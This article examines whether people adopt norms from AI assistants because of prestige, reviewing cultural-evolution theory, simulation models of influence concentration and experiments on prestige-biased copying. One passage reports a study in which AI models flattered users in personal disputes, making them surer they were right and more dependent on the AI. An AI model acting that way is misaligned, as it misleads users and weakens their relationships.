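# Prestige-biased norm transmission between language models and the people who consult them

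## Prestige, norms and language models: the ideas needed

Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people because others respect or pay attention to them, regardless of what they are saying. Anthropologists and psychologists developed the idea to explain how a few hunters, healers or elders can shape what a whole community believes and approves of. It has become relevant to AI assistants (public chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) because a very large number of people now take advice from the same few assistants.

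Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether it would be wrong to skip her cousin's wedding. The trip is expensive and the two were never close. The assistant answers that she has no duty to go, as long as she declines early and sends a kind note. She stays at home. Over the same year, millions of other people ask the same system much the same question and get much the same answer. If enough of them come to feel that an early apology is sufficient, and begin to expect their relatives to agree, the norm about family weddings has shifted. It may have shifted because the advice was good, or simply because so many people read it. But people may also have given the advice extra weight because of its source. Only that extra weight counts as prestige bias, and it is harder to demonstrate than it may seem.

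The audience is large enough for the question to matter. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from the end of September, reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Users are also concentrated on a few products. In February, Fortune (2026) reported figures from the data firm Apptopia that gave ChatGPT 45.3% of the app market and Google's Gemini 25.2%. Together they held about 70%, even though ChatGPT's share had fallen from 69.1% a year earlier. These figures don't measure how often people ask moral questions. OpenAI's examples of the decisions people bring to ChatGPT, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), were things like choosing software, looking for a job and planning a renovation.

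### Whom people copy

Social learning is learning that depends on observing other individuals or what they produce, as when a child learns to tie a knot by watching her sister or by studying a knot her sister tied. The demonstrator is the person or system that a learner copies. (Most of the literature says "model", which could be confused with "language model" here.) A norm is a shared standard of what people should or should not do, which they expect each other to follow. For example, people in some Fijian villages expect pregnant and breastfeeding women not to eat certain sea creatures.

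Prestige is respect and attention that people give freely to someone they think skilled or knowledgeable. It differs from dominance, which is rank that rests on force or the threat of it. People give way to a bully and then keep their distance, but they seek out a prestigious person and stay to watch. The standard account of how prestige arose is Henrich and Gil-White's *The evolution of prestige* (2001). It begins with a group in which some people hunt or heal better than others and learners can roughly tell who they are. Learners gain by copying the best, but they have to get near a hunter to copy him, so they offer respect, help and gifts in return for access. Everyone can see this deference, so a newcomer who cannot judge hunting skill directly can copy the person others defer to. Skill is hard to judge directly because even an excellent hunter can go a long time without a large kill.

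Prestige bias is one of several tendencies that could guide the newcomer, and a single hunting camp is enough to tell them apart:

- Success bias is copying whoever visibly performs best: the novice counts the carcasses and copies the bow of the man who brought home the most.
- Prestige bias is copying a demonstrator because of the respect or attention he receives: the novice has seen no carcasses, but copies the man whom the others crowd round to watch.
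- Conformist bias is adopting the majority's view more often than its share alone would predict: six hunters in ten use feathered arrows, and nine novices in ten take them up.
- Content bias is adopting or passing on an idea because of what is in it: a story about rotten meat goes round the camp because it is disgusting, whoever told it first.

Jiménez and Mesoudi's (2019) review, *Prestige-biased social learning*, separates two kinds of cue that people use to recognise prestige. First-order cues belong to the demonstrator, such as a doctor's title, an expensive suit or a confident manner. Second-order cues lie in how others treat the demonstrator, such as how many people watch or copy him. A crowd of admirers is harder to fake than confidence, so it ought to be the better guide.

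An assistant offers both sorts of cue. It writes fluently and seldom sounds unsure, and most users know that many other people consult it. But the theory fits assistants only partly. The exchange of deference for access is central to Henrich and Gil-White's account, and users do not have to defer to ChatGPT to get access to it, so only the habit of reading the cues could carry over. Some use is also not freely given attention. An employee whose firm requires an assistant does not confer prestige on it by using it.

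It is also unclear whether being consulted is the same as being respected. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) measured prestige as the number of times other players had already copied someone. By that measure, a popular assistant has more prestige than any human being. In *Rethinking prestige bias*, the philosopher Azita Chellappoo (2020) objects to such measures because plenty of people revered Stephen Hawking without wanting to copy him, and because an experimenter who defines prestige as being watched has assumed part of the theory under test. People constantly consult bus timetables without admiring them, so usage figures alone cannot establish that assistants have prestige. That would also require some sign that users look up to them.

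### How a norm gets into an assistant's answer

Companies build an assistant in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) processes an enormous body of text, most of it by people, and predicts each next word from the words before it. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct word slightly more probable. The resulting network can continue an etiquette column or a sermon about family duty equally well, and has no settled position on weddings until post-training gives it one. In a common post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces several answers, people pick the ones they prefer, and further adjustment makes similar answers more likely. Developers may also train the model to follow a written set of principles. Norms can enter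 through the choice of text, the raters' preferences or the wording of the principles.

The prompt is all the text the model receives when it answers: the company's standing instructions, the user's question, and any documents the user pastes in or the software fetches. The numbers in the network normally stay fixed while the model answers, but the output depends on the whole prompt, so putting "according to the Archbishop of Canterbury" before an opinion can change the answer even if the opinion stays the same. A prestigious source can therefore influence a language model in two ways. Its name can appear in the prompt, or its writings can carry extra weight in training, for instance because a filter for text quality favours them.

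This leaves two claims to examine. The first is that people take up the norms assistants state because assistants have prestige. The second is that language models take up norms because the sources of those norms have prestige, where "take up" means only that the model's answers or actions move towards the norm. Either claim could be true without the other, so each needs its own evidence. If both are true, a respected institution's view of family duty could pass into an assistant's answers and then to users who never see the institution's name.

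### The "Machine culture" proposal

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of the idea that people might learn their culture from chatbots. Its co-authors include Joseph Henrich, one of the two originators of the prestige theory. The paper starts from the view that culture evolves because ideas and practices vary, pass from person to person, and survive or die out depending on how many people adopt them. It argues that intelligent machines are changing all three processes at once. It discusses chatbots mainly as part of the second process, transmission, in which they act as "cultural models", or demonstrators.

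The paper is a Perspective, a kind of article that sets out an argument and an agenda, and it contains no new experiment. It supports its point about chatbots with examples from the first year of ChatGPT, when students had it do their homework, office workers had it summarise documents, and programmers had it write code. Its table of possible effects on culture is headed "tentative conjectures".

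The paper's strongest evidence concerns Go programs rather than language models. Professional Go players improved very little between 1950 and 2016, as judged by a program stronger than any human. Their play then suddenly improved after March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Some of the improvement came from copying AlphaGo's moves, and some from new moves that players devised themselves. So people do learn from machines, and quickly. But AlphaGo had won in public, and professionals could try out its moves for themselves, so success bias and the merit of the moves are enough to explain the episode without prestige. An answer to a question about a cousin's wedding can't be scored like a game of Go, so the Go evidence is of little use for understanding such cases.

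In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann and colleagues mention prestige once, in a list of cues that learners use, alongside competence, success, knowledge and similarity. They did not claim that chatbots have prestige. They listed measuring machine influence on culture as an open problem and considered two possible futures, one in which a few uniform systems narrow the range of human culture and another in which personalised assistants each confirm their own user's outlook. Prestige could spread a common norm in the first future, but in the second it would mostly entrench what people already thought.

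A competing view suggests that prestige may be irrelevant. As *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) recounts, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued in 2025 that large models resemble markets, bureaucracies and the printing press more than they resemble agents. A printing press changes what people believe by changing what they get to read, whether or not they respect it. If assistants work like that, their influence depends on exposure. An experiment can test the two views by showing the same words to the same kinds of readers under different names. Changing the name should change the words' influence if prestige matters, but not if only exposure does.

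### Telling prestige from its rivals

To show prestige bias, a study has to hold fixed what the learner reads and how often, and vary only the standing of the source. Experimenters usually do this by changing the source label, which states who wrote the text, and leaving the text itself unchanged. The effect of prestige is the share of people who accept a norm after reading a text under a respected name, minus the share who accept it after reading the same text under an undistinguished one. In a hypothetical example, 20% of people accept the norm without reading anything, 30% after reading the text under the undistinguished name, and 40% after reading it under the respected name. The text then accounts for ten percentage points of the increase and the name for another ten, so attributing the whole rise from 20% to 40% to prestige would double its actual effect.

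Alberto Acerbi and Jamshid Tehrani ran a simple experiment with quotations, which Jiménez and Mesoudi describe. Some participants saw a saying under a famous name, such as Vincent van Gogh, and others saw it under an invented one, such as Winston Perkins. The famous names made no detectable difference to how much people liked the saying. However, readers may have supposed that Perkins was somebody important they had not heard of, so a careful study also asks participants how they regard the source.

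Four other explanations can produce what looks like prestige bias, and each calls for its own precaution.

| Rival explanation | How it would work in the wedding case | What a study has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The woman has met the assistant's view ten times and her aunt's once | Show each text equally often |
| Argument quality | The answer gave better reasons than her aunt did | Keep the wording identical |
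| Proven accuracy | The assistant was right about her tax form and her rash | Give no track record, or the same one for every source |
| Conformity | She reads the answer as a report of what most people think | State the majority's view separately and keep it constant |

Exposure is hard to separate from prestige because prestige may work partly through attention. People may read a respected source more closely and remember more of it. A study should therefore equalise how often participants see the text without forcing them to read it equally closely, which could remove some of the effect it is trying to measure. The number of users also combines exposure and prestige, since a billion weekly users means a great deal of exposure and the figure is a second-order cue of prestige to anyone who has heard it.

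Prestige is hardest to separate from accuracy. Changing a text's label from "a stranger" to "ChatGPT" changes, among other things, how well informed readers think the writer is, so a different response to the two labels may be no more than sensible inference. Chellappoo raises this objection to the whole literature, arguing that much apparent prestige bias could be ordinary people pursuing their goals, who copy a respected person when they have reason to think it will help. A separate bias is needed as an explanation only if people copy the prestigious more than such reasoning would warrant, for example where standing has nothing to do with skill. Norms are a good place to look for that, because an assistant's record on tax forms is weak evidence about what one owes a cousin. Someone who defers to it on weddings because of the tax forms is treating it as an authority in a field where it has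 not earned that standing. The distinction also matters for how norms spread, since a user who was merely reasoning should stop deferring once she learns that the assistant has no special knowledge of family duty.

The content of an answer matters even when nobody is comparing arguments, because people like to hear that they are in the right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested leading models on personal disputes and found that they endorsed people's conduct too readily, even in posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the poster to be at fault. In the paper's experiments, people who received flattering answers became surer that they were right, less willing to mend the relationship and more trusting of the AI. The woman with the wedding invitation may have accepted the answer because it let her stay at home.

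### Facts, norms and conduct

Much research on advice uses questions with correct answers. Brand and colleagues' experiment, for instance, was a general-knowledge quiz. Such a result shows that a source can change a factual belief, which is not enough to show that it can change a norm. If the woman is told that a third of invited guests decline, she may revise her estimate of how common declining is but still think it rude. She may also decide that it is not rude and still expect her family to be furious, so her opinion can change without the norm changing. Since a norm exists only where people share a standard and expect one another to keep it, the most direct evidence would come from measuring what people approve of, what they believe others approve of, and whether both change together across a group. Few experiments measure all of that, so most of the evidence is about individual opinions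 and does not by itself show that norms change.

What people say can also differ from what they do. Jiménez and Mesoudi warn that prestige may affect, to different degrees, what people remember, like, pass on and do. In an experiment they give as an example, people were no better at passing on anti-vaccination messages than other messages, but an exploratory analysis suggested that these messages had a particularly strong effect on vaccination decisions when they came from doctors. Recording only the retelling would have missed this effect. Similarly, a language model that endorses a norm in a questionnaire may not follow it when carrying out a task.

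## Mathematical models of how prestige concentrates influence

A mathematical model of prestige gives every member of an imaginary population a rule for choosing whom to copy, then applies the rule repeatedly to find where influence ends up. The main result is that a modest change in how strongly people respond to prestige can move a group from roughly equal influence to near-total deference to one member. Such consequences are hard to guess without a model, but no model of this kind can establish that real people follow the rule.

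### Why people copy what they cannot judge

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out much of the underlying theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They start from the idea that people often cannot tell good practice from bad by trying it. Their later essay *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* describes a young Aleut hunter looking at the kayaks his father and cousins use. Frames, keels, joints and skins all vary, so there are an enormous number of possible designs, and he can test only one or two changes. He will usually do better by copying his relatives. Boyd and Richerson argue that when the best option is hard to identify, natural selection favours learners who imitate a great deal and put little confidence in their own experience.

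Customs are harder to judge than boats. Boyd and Richerson count family organisation among the traits that are difficult to try out and whose effects are difficult to observe. One person would struggle to work out how many husbands are best, or what mixture of work and family brings the most happiness. Whether to attend a cousin's wedding is a smaller question of the same sort.

This explains why people imitate, but not how a learner chooses whom to imitate. *The evolution of prestige* filled that gap with its theory that learners defer to people in exchange for access to them. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) set out the theory as a sequence in which people first ranked demonstrators by skill, then deferred to the best, and only later treated other people's deference as a sign of skill.

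The order matters because the third step depends on information from the first. A newcomer who follows the crowd benefits from all the hunts the crowd has watched. If the crowd's members have watched no hunts and have only followed each other, their deference contains no information about hunting, although it looks the same from outside.

### How useless and harmful traits spread

Even when people choose a skilled person to learn from, they pick up more than the skill. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl who wants to hunt as well as the best hunter in her community. He leaves early in the morning, eats a lot of carrots, says a quick prayer before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. She cannot tell which of these habits help, so she copies most of them. The theory therefore predicts that people copy a prestigious person's traits in bundles.

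Fieldwork in Fiji fits the prediction. Villagers were about seven times as willing to learn about yams from someone they considered the best yam grower. They were also two to three times as willing to learn from that person about fishing and medicinal plants, even after the researchers controlled for how good villagers thought the person was at those. If people treat assistants the same way, an assistant that helps someone with a tax form would gain some authority when it gives them advice about a wedding.

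Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial *Model 4* simulates how far a useless habit can travel in a bundle. Each of 10,000 people has either a useful trait or an inferior alternative, and also one of two habits that make no difference to anything. The useful trait raises a person's payoff by 10%. In every generation, each learner picks a demonstrator with a probability proportional to that person's payoff and copies both the trait and the habit. If p is the share of people with the useful trait and a is its advantage, the share in the next generation is

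p′ = p(1 + a) / (1 + ap)

When a = 0.1 and 1% of the population starts with the useful trait, the trait spreads to more than half the population after about 48 generations. Nearly everyone who has it at the start also has the first of the two useless habits, and that habit also spreads to almost the whole population. When Mesoudi removes the initial link between trait and habit, the habit drifts up or down at random. Learners here choose demonstrators by success, not prestige, but the same should happen with any quality that draws learners to a person instead of to a particular trait.

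Harmful traits can spread too, and Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book describes a way in which they might grow steadily more extreme. Suppose that fans copy a footballer's tattoos and also his taste for tattoos. The next generation then admires people with more tattoos, copies them, and acquires a stronger taste still. Boyd and Richerson called this a runaway process and compared it to the evolution of the peacock's tail, in which the tail and the preference for it are inherited together. Their possible human case was competitive yam-growing in Micronesia. They have also applied the reasoning to falling birth rates, in a passage that the blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* reproduces. Values that bring prestige and wealth in modern societies may leave people with fewer children, yet spread because others imitate the prestigious. (This is harm only in the biological sense of leaving fewer descendants,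 and plenty of people would call it an improvement.)

### Leaders who spread cooperation

The same copying can spread norms that disadvantage the individual but benefit the group, and Henrich and colleagues built their model to find out when. In the model, children learn either to contribute to joint work, such as a turtle hunt, or to shirk, and they tend to copy adults who have done well. As adults, they join groups of n people in which one prestigious leader acts first. Anyone who contributes incurs a cost c and produces a benefit b, which the whole group shares equally. Each follower copies the leader with probability p and otherwise does what they learned in childhood. The next generation of children then copies these adults, again favouring those who did well.

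A shirker always does better than a contributor in the same group, so one would expect contributing to die out. It can survive if contributors tend to find themselves among other contributors, and a shared leader brings this about. Two followers will both have copied the leader with probability p × p. In a large group the leader's own contribution hardly counts, and contributing spreads when

p²b > c

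The benefit must exceed four times the cost if followers copy the leader half the time, about twice the cost if they copy 70% of the time, and 25 times the cost if they copy 20% of the time. The leader in this model gives no reasons and punishes nobody. A costly rule becomes worth keeping because people who learn from the same source become more alike. Two cousins who consult the same assistant could become more alike in the same way. If each adopts its view half the time, both will adopt it in a quarter of cases.

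Henrich and colleagues then let some followers revert to what they had learned as children. If only half of the copied behaviour lasts, p² is multiplied by a half, and the benefit has to be twice as large as before. If none lasts, contributing cannot spread in a large group. Going along with a leader out of politeness or fear therefore has almost no long-run effect. Followers have to keep the behaviour and pass it on, so it is worth checking whether any effect found in an experiment with an assistant is still there a month later.

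Henrich and colleagues treated p as independent of audience size, partly because a large crowd of admirers may itself make a leader more persuasive. They suggest that writing, radio and television can keep one leader's influence high in a very large group. They did not estimate p from data, so the model gives conditions under which cooperation can spread but does not predict that it will. The model also covers only what people do, while a norm in the full sense would also require followers to expect contributions from each other.

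### Fixed prestige and growing prestige

In that model, the modeller sets a leader's influence at a fixed value. This works for first-order cues such as a title or an expensive suit, but second-order cues grow as people respond to them. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, simulated both kinds to see whether the difference matters. Each population had 100 members, who each held one of two arbitrary traits. At each of 1,000 steps, everyone chose a demonstrator and copied that person's trait, and then a few people switched traits at random.

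When prestige is fixed, the probability of choosing person k is

q_k = v_k^ξ / (v_1^ξ + v_2^ξ + … + v_N^ξ)

Here v_k is the prestige of person k, N is the number of people, and ξ is the strength of prestige bias. At ξ = 0 everyone is equally likely to be chosen, and at ξ = 1 a person with ten times the prestige is ten times as likely. Nakata and colleagues gave ten people a prestige of 10 and the other ninety a prestige of 1. In the version with second-order cues, they replaced v_k with w_k,t, the number of times others had chosen person k by time t, starting from 1 for everyone.

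When random switching was rare (0.05% per step), the two versions behaved similarly. One trait soon took over nearly the whole population, and the other occasionally displaced it. When switching was more common (1% per step), the two traits fluctuated under fixed prestige and neither stayed dominant. With growing prestige, one trait still took over, but the dominant trait changed more often and more suddenly. At ξ = 1, more than 80% of the population sometimes switched in a single step.

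The reason is how much influence any one person has. With fixed prestige and ξ = 0.4, the setting Nakata and colleagues used for their main illustrations, the formula gives each of the ten prestigious people only about 2% of all choices, so little changes if one of them switches. When prestige grows with copying, a few people come to hold most of it, and when one of them switches at random, their many followers switch too. Nakata and colleagues conclude that the unequal distribution of prestige causes the effect, and that fixed prestige would have much the same effect if it were equally uneven. Growing prestige differs mainly in that it produces this inequality by itself, even among equally skilled people.

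Their second model has a feature they consider unrealistic, which is that almost everyone ended up permanently choosing the same person. The formula makes this hard to avoid because someone with a count of zero has no chance of being chosen and so can never recover, whereas people do sometimes listen to newcomers in real life.

### When one demonstrator takes over

Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, used a rule that leaves room for newcomers. The weight that an observer gives to a possible demonstrator is

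w = (1 + P)^s · e^(−dD)

P is the demonstrator's prestige, which rises by one each time someone else defers to them and fades over time. The added 1 gives people with no prestige some weight. The exponent s is prestige sensitivity, which is how sharply observers distinguish between more and less prestigious people. D is the distance between observer and demonstrator, d is the penalty for distance, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. At d = 1.5, someone one unit away keeps about 22% of the weight they would have right next to the observer, and someone two units away keeps about 5%. At d = 0, distance makes no difference. The observer's chance of choosing a given demonstrator is that demonstrator's weight divided by the total weight of everyone in the population.

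Morgan and colleagues placed 400 simulated people at random on a surface whose edges wrap around, so nobody was on the boundary. Distance can represent geography or anything else that limits influence, such as kinship. Everyone began with a different belief, which had no effect on how well they did. At each step, people either invented a new belief (with a probability between 0.1% and 10%) or deferred to someone and adopted that person's belief. The researchers ran every combination of settings 12 times for 400 steps and measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal prestige and 1 when one person has all of it.

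Prestige sensitivity accounted for 58% of the variation in inequality, and the distance penalty accounted for 1%. The rate of invention and the rate at which prestige faded made no difference. When distance did not matter, influence stayed fairly equal up to a sensitivity of about 1.25 and then became very unequal. At 1.5 and above, the entire population deferred to a single person.

An example shows why the change is so abrupt. In a group of 100 people at d = 0, one person has a prestige of 9 and the other 99 have none. Each of the 99 has a weight of 1 whatever the sensitivity, while the prestigious person has a weight of 10^s. The last column of the table assumes that all 100 people choose once, that the choices fall as expected, and that old prestige fades at the slowest rate Morgan and colleagues used.

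| Prestige sensitivity (s) | Weight of the prestigious person | Share of choices | Share in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 24% | about 42% |
| 2.76 | 575 | 85% | over 99% |

At a sensitivity of 1, people respond in proportion to prestige, so a lead of ten to one doesn't grow. Above 1, they respond more than proportionally, so each round of choices widens the gap, and people respond to that wider gap in the next round. The prestigious person doesn't have to be better in any way for this to happen. In the simulation, everyone started level, and whoever got ahead did so by luck.

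A distance penalty makes the change smaller. When the penalty is high, a prestigious person cannot reach everyone, so several local leaders share the population. At low sensitivity, however, the penalty makes influence slightly less equal, because people with many neighbours gain influence from their location alone.

### Measuring how sensitive people are to prestige

The bottom row of the table uses 2.76 because Morgan and colleagues measured that value in people. They recruited 800 participants online and put them into 80 groups of 10. On each trial, participants looked for one second at 80 blue and yellow dots, 42 of them in one colour, and judged which colour was in the majority. They were right about 65% of the time. After ten trials alone, they did forty more in which they first made their own judgment and then had to choose a group member whose answer would become their final one.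 An anonymous table showed how often the group had copied each member so far (the measure of prestige) and how many of that member's recent unaided judgments had been correct. Participants earned a bonus for every correct answer, including copied ones.

The researchers varied how much the table revealed about accuracy by having it cover the last one, three, five or ten trials. Each version went to 20 groups. Many people dropped out or ran out of time, so only 501 finished every trial. The main analysis used 20,035 decisions by 638 people. The first column of figures below gives the weight that participants put on prestige relative to accuracy. The second, calculated from the estimated weights, gives the approximate share of a typical participant's choices that prestige accounted for.

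| Accuracy shown for | Weight of prestige relative to accuracy | Share of choices due to prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Last trial only (poor) | 3.35 | 75% |
| Last 3 trials (moderate) | 0.70 | 39% |
| Last 5 trials (rich) | 0.41 | 29% |
| Last 10 trials (very rich) | 0.40 | 28% |

So participants relied mostly on prestige when they had little other information, and mostly on accuracy when they could see it. The change was gradual, and prestige still had some influence even when the table covered ten trials.

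The measured sensitivity of 2.76 (95% interval 2.61 to 2.91) is well above the level at which the simulated population converged on one person, but real groups do not necessarily do the same. The estimate covers only the part of participants' choices that depended on prestige, and the analysis has separate terms for accuracy and random choice. In the experiment, the prestigious person in the example would therefore have drawn less than 85%. The Gini coefficient within the groups averaged 0.47, which indicates high but far from total inequality. Morgan and colleagues think that it was probably still rising when the forty trials ended, and that attention to accuracy held it down.

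Their most useful result for moral advice is about how well prestige tracked skill. In the very rich condition, participants whose accuracy was one standard deviation above their group's average ended with about 50% more prestige than an average member. In the poor condition the difference was only about 8%, and the data were compatible with no difference. Several people who were bad at the task became popular. Participants relied on prestige most where it was least informative, since a group that can't see who is skilled has no information to pool.

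It is less clear whether this amounts to a bias. One trial's result is weak evidence of a person's skill, so participants in the poor condition had no good cue available, and the instructions required them to copy somebody. Following the crowd may have been a sensible guess. The experiment doesn't rule out Azita Chellappoo's suspicion that ordinary reasoning explains much of what researchers call prestige bias. Jiménez and Mesoudi found that the field evidence linking prestige to skill is also mixed. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, hunters with a high reputation did better on three of four tests of hunting ability. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one study found that respect was associated with hunting ability, but another found no link between men's standing and their knowledge of medicinal plants.

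Morgan and colleagues also asked whether evolution could have produced such a high sensitivity. They simulated 2,000 people in groups of 20, who differed in ability and chose whom to defer to over 40 trials. People who deferred to abler group members left more offspring, who inherited their parents' sensitivities with small random changes. After 5,000 generations, prestige sensitivity settled at around 3, close to the measured value, and sensitivity to accuracy settled at about 20, compared with a measured 22. The simulation also suggested that both should rise a little as accuracy information improves, and the researchers found that pattern when they reanalysed their experiment.

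The simulation made one wrong prediction. Simulated people always evolved to put more weight on prestige than on accuracy, whereas participants did the reverse in three of the four conditions. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people have learned to discount prestige somewhat because, outside a simulation, irrelevant things can distort it. The agreement on sensitivity is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for an evolved instinct than it seems. The simulation selects for settings that lead people to able group members, and the experiment paid participants to find accurate ones, so participants might have arrived at similar settings simply by working out how to earn the bonus.

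### A source that everyone can reach

A popular assistant seems to meet both conditions for extreme concentration. Anyone with a phone can reach it, so the distance penalty is close to zero. Users also have almost no record of its accuracy on moral questions, which resembles an extreme version of the poor condition. Applied literally, the models predict that most people would end up deferring to one source, and that its lead could owe more to early luck than to the quality of its advice. Users could then infer little about the quality of the advice from the assistant's popularity. Nakata and colleagues also found that a norm held in place by one source can change very quickly. For an assistant, the equivalent of a random switch would be a new version that changes the answer to the wedding question overnight.

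The market has not matched this prediction so far. ChatGPT lost about a third of its share of the app market in a year, whereas the formula predicts that a leader with no distance penalty and followers as sensitive as Morgan's participants would keep nearly all of its share. The formula omits several reasons people choose an assistant, including its price, its performance at work and whether it comes with their phone. Users also do not see how often others have deferred to each assistant on family matters, while Morgan's participants saw exact figures on every trial.

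Distance may not be close to zero either, at least for norms. If it includes kinship as well as geography, a mother's view of a family wedding starts with a large advantage over a chatbot's. People also have ways of resisting prestige. Morgan and colleagues mention the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, who insult the meat that a successful hunter brings home, and the Aché of Paraguay, whose hunters leave a kill outside the camp for others to find. It is unknown whether jokes about chatbot errors have a similar effect.

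The models also assume that a demonstrator holds one belief at a time, which every follower copies. An assistant's answer depends on how the user phrases the question, and a flattering assistant may side with both the cousin who stays away and the cousin who feels snubbed. Millions of people could then defer to the same source without coming to share a norm, and the p² in the cooperation model would overstate how alike they had become. Leaders in that model have an incentive to spread cooperation because they receive a share of what their followers produce, but an assistant doesn't have to live with the family customs it encourages. None of these models includes a demonstrator that learns from its followers' writing, although more recent simulations with language models do.

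The hardest problem is that concentration alone is not evidence of prestige. Morgan and colleagues point out that their weighting rule is equivalent to one that network scientists use for preferential attachment, in which things that already have many connections attract more. A website can gain links this way because people keep coming across it, whether or not anyone admires it. Mesoudi gives a similar warning in *Model 4*, where copying successful people and copying useful traits produce almost identical curves. If one assistant's view of family duty spread through a population, we could not tell from the shape of the spread whether people respected the assistant or had just seen its answer more often than any other.

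## Experiments on when people copy prestigious people

Unlike the shape of a curve, an experiment can separate the effect of prestige from that of exposure. Jiménez and Mesoudi reviewed the early experiments in 2019 and found "mixed support" for prestige bias in both adults and children. Later studies have made it clearer that people mostly use prestige when they lack a better guide and when the person earned the prestige at a similar task. Even then, the effect of prestige can be small compared with that of the content people hear.

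### Children and the adult whom others watch

Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, showed 23 children, aged about four, a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways. Two bystanders stood between the adults and watched only one of them for ten seconds. In other clips, without the bystanders, each adult picked a cracker, a coloured drink and a way of using a new toy, and gave the made-up name "stroop" to one of two objects. The children then chose from the same options. The odds that they followed an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult (95% interval 1.22 to 4.58). This is equivalent to following the watched adult in about six choices out of ten.

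The bystanders only looked. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, bystanders nodded or shook their heads, so the children in that experiment might have been following the bystanders' agreement instead of their attention.

A second experiment, with 48 slightly younger children, tested whether the effect carried over between kinds of task. Some children saw bystanders watch an adult drawing or building, and others saw them watch an adult eating or drinking. All the children then faced choices of both kinds. They followed the watched adult about 69% of the time when the choice matched what the bystanders had been watching, and about 52% of the time when it didn't, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Chudek and colleagues also report the matching result as an odds ratio of 4.75 (95% interval 1.91 to 11.8), which expresses the same 69% by comparing odds of roughly 69 to 31 for the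 watched adult with odds of roughly 31 to 69 for the ignored one.

The difference between matching and non-matching tasks helps rule out a simple attention-based explanation. If the bystanders' gaze had only made one adult easier to remember, children should have followed her on snacks as readily as on toys. The copying also does not seem to have been deliberate, since only 22 of the 48 children would say which adult the bystanders had watched, and only 12 of those were right.

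These samples are small and have wide margins of error. A later experiment by Chudek and other colleagues, which Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, found no such effect. Children aged two to seven watched adults use some obviously unnecessary steps to get stickers out of a puzzle box. The children copied these steps equally often whether other people had watched the adult or ignored them. But they also copied successful and unsuccessful adults equally often, so the result may reflect how young children copy a sequence of actions more than how they respond to prestige.

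### When people can see the scores

Experiments with adults often use quizzes, because a quiz shows whether the people with prestige know more. Brand and colleagues' 2020 quiz had 269 online participants in groups of up to ten and offered a $20 bonus to anyone who scored over 85%. Each of the 100 questions had two possible answers. Players could answer for themselves or press "Ask Someone Else" and use another player's answer. They did not find out during the game which answers were right.

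The researchers let prestige develop over the first 40 questions and tested its use over the remaining 60. They compared three sets of ten groups:

- In one set, players who wanted to copy could at first see everyone's score. They later chose between seeing how often others had copied each person and seeing random ID numbers.
- In another set, players at first saw only random ID numbers, so how often others copied someone had nothing to do with knowledge. They later had the same choice between copying counts and ID numbers.
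- In the remaining set, players at first saw scores and later chose between scores and copying counts.

Players used prestige when it reflected skill and scores were unavailable. In the first set, they preferred the copying counts to the ID numbers at a rate equivalent to picking the counts about 96% of the time. In the last set, they picked the scores about 97% of the time. Those who looked at the counts nearly always chose the most-copied person available.

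The second set matters most for moral advice, since it shows what people do when a reputation isn't evidence of skill. Brand and colleagues predicted that players in this set would have no preference for the copying counts, and they report no strong evidence of one. But their estimate corresponds to players picking the copying counts about 83% of the time, with an 89% interval of 44% to 97%, which is too imprecise to show that people ignore this kind of prestige. Players in these groups did copy less, on 9% of the later questions compared with 13.5% in the first set. The three best players in the whole experiment, who each scored over 90%, happened to be in these groups, but others copied them only two, three and five times.

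The cost of better information also affects how much people rely on prestige. In a pilot study in Finland, players guessed a hidden pattern and could copy each other's guesses. They relied on prestige least when they could see scores for free. When they had to pay to see scores, they relied on prestige as much as when it was the only information they had.

Other experiments suggest that people still use prestige when they have more direct information about success or accuracy. Jiménez and Mesoudi describe a 2012 experiment by Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi in which players designed virtual arrowheads and saw fictional figures for how long others had looked at each design. When players could also see real scores, they relied on the two about equally. The scores appeared only in the last of three rounds, so players may already have got used to the viewing times. Morgan and colleagues likewise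 found that people gave prestige some weight even when they had good information about accuracy.

### Whether prestige carries over to other subjects

Henrich and Gil-White predicted that prestigious people would be influential beyond their own field. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan tested this in *Trusting the experts* (2021) by running the quiz again with 397 people. The questions covered geography, art history, languages and the weights of objects. During the first 60 questions, players who wanted to copy could see how others had scored on the current topic. During the last 40, they chose between two kinds of information, and the options varied by group. The preference percentages below are converted from the researchers' estimates.

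| Choice of information | What players preferred | Strength of preference | Share of questions on which players copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times copied on this topic, or on a different topic | This topic | about 95% | 18% |
| Times copied on all topics, or on a different topic | All topics | about 92% | 14% |
| Times copied on this topic, or on all topics | This topic | about 94% | 20% |
| Times copied on a different topic, or a random ID number | A different topic | about 89% | 7% |

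The bottom row offers some support for prestige that crosses subjects, since players would rather copy someone with a reputation in art than someone with a random number. But they rarely copied anyone in those groups, and when they did, it was reasonable, because a reputation in art was a weak sign of knowing some geography. People who did well on one topic tended to do fairly well on the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.55.

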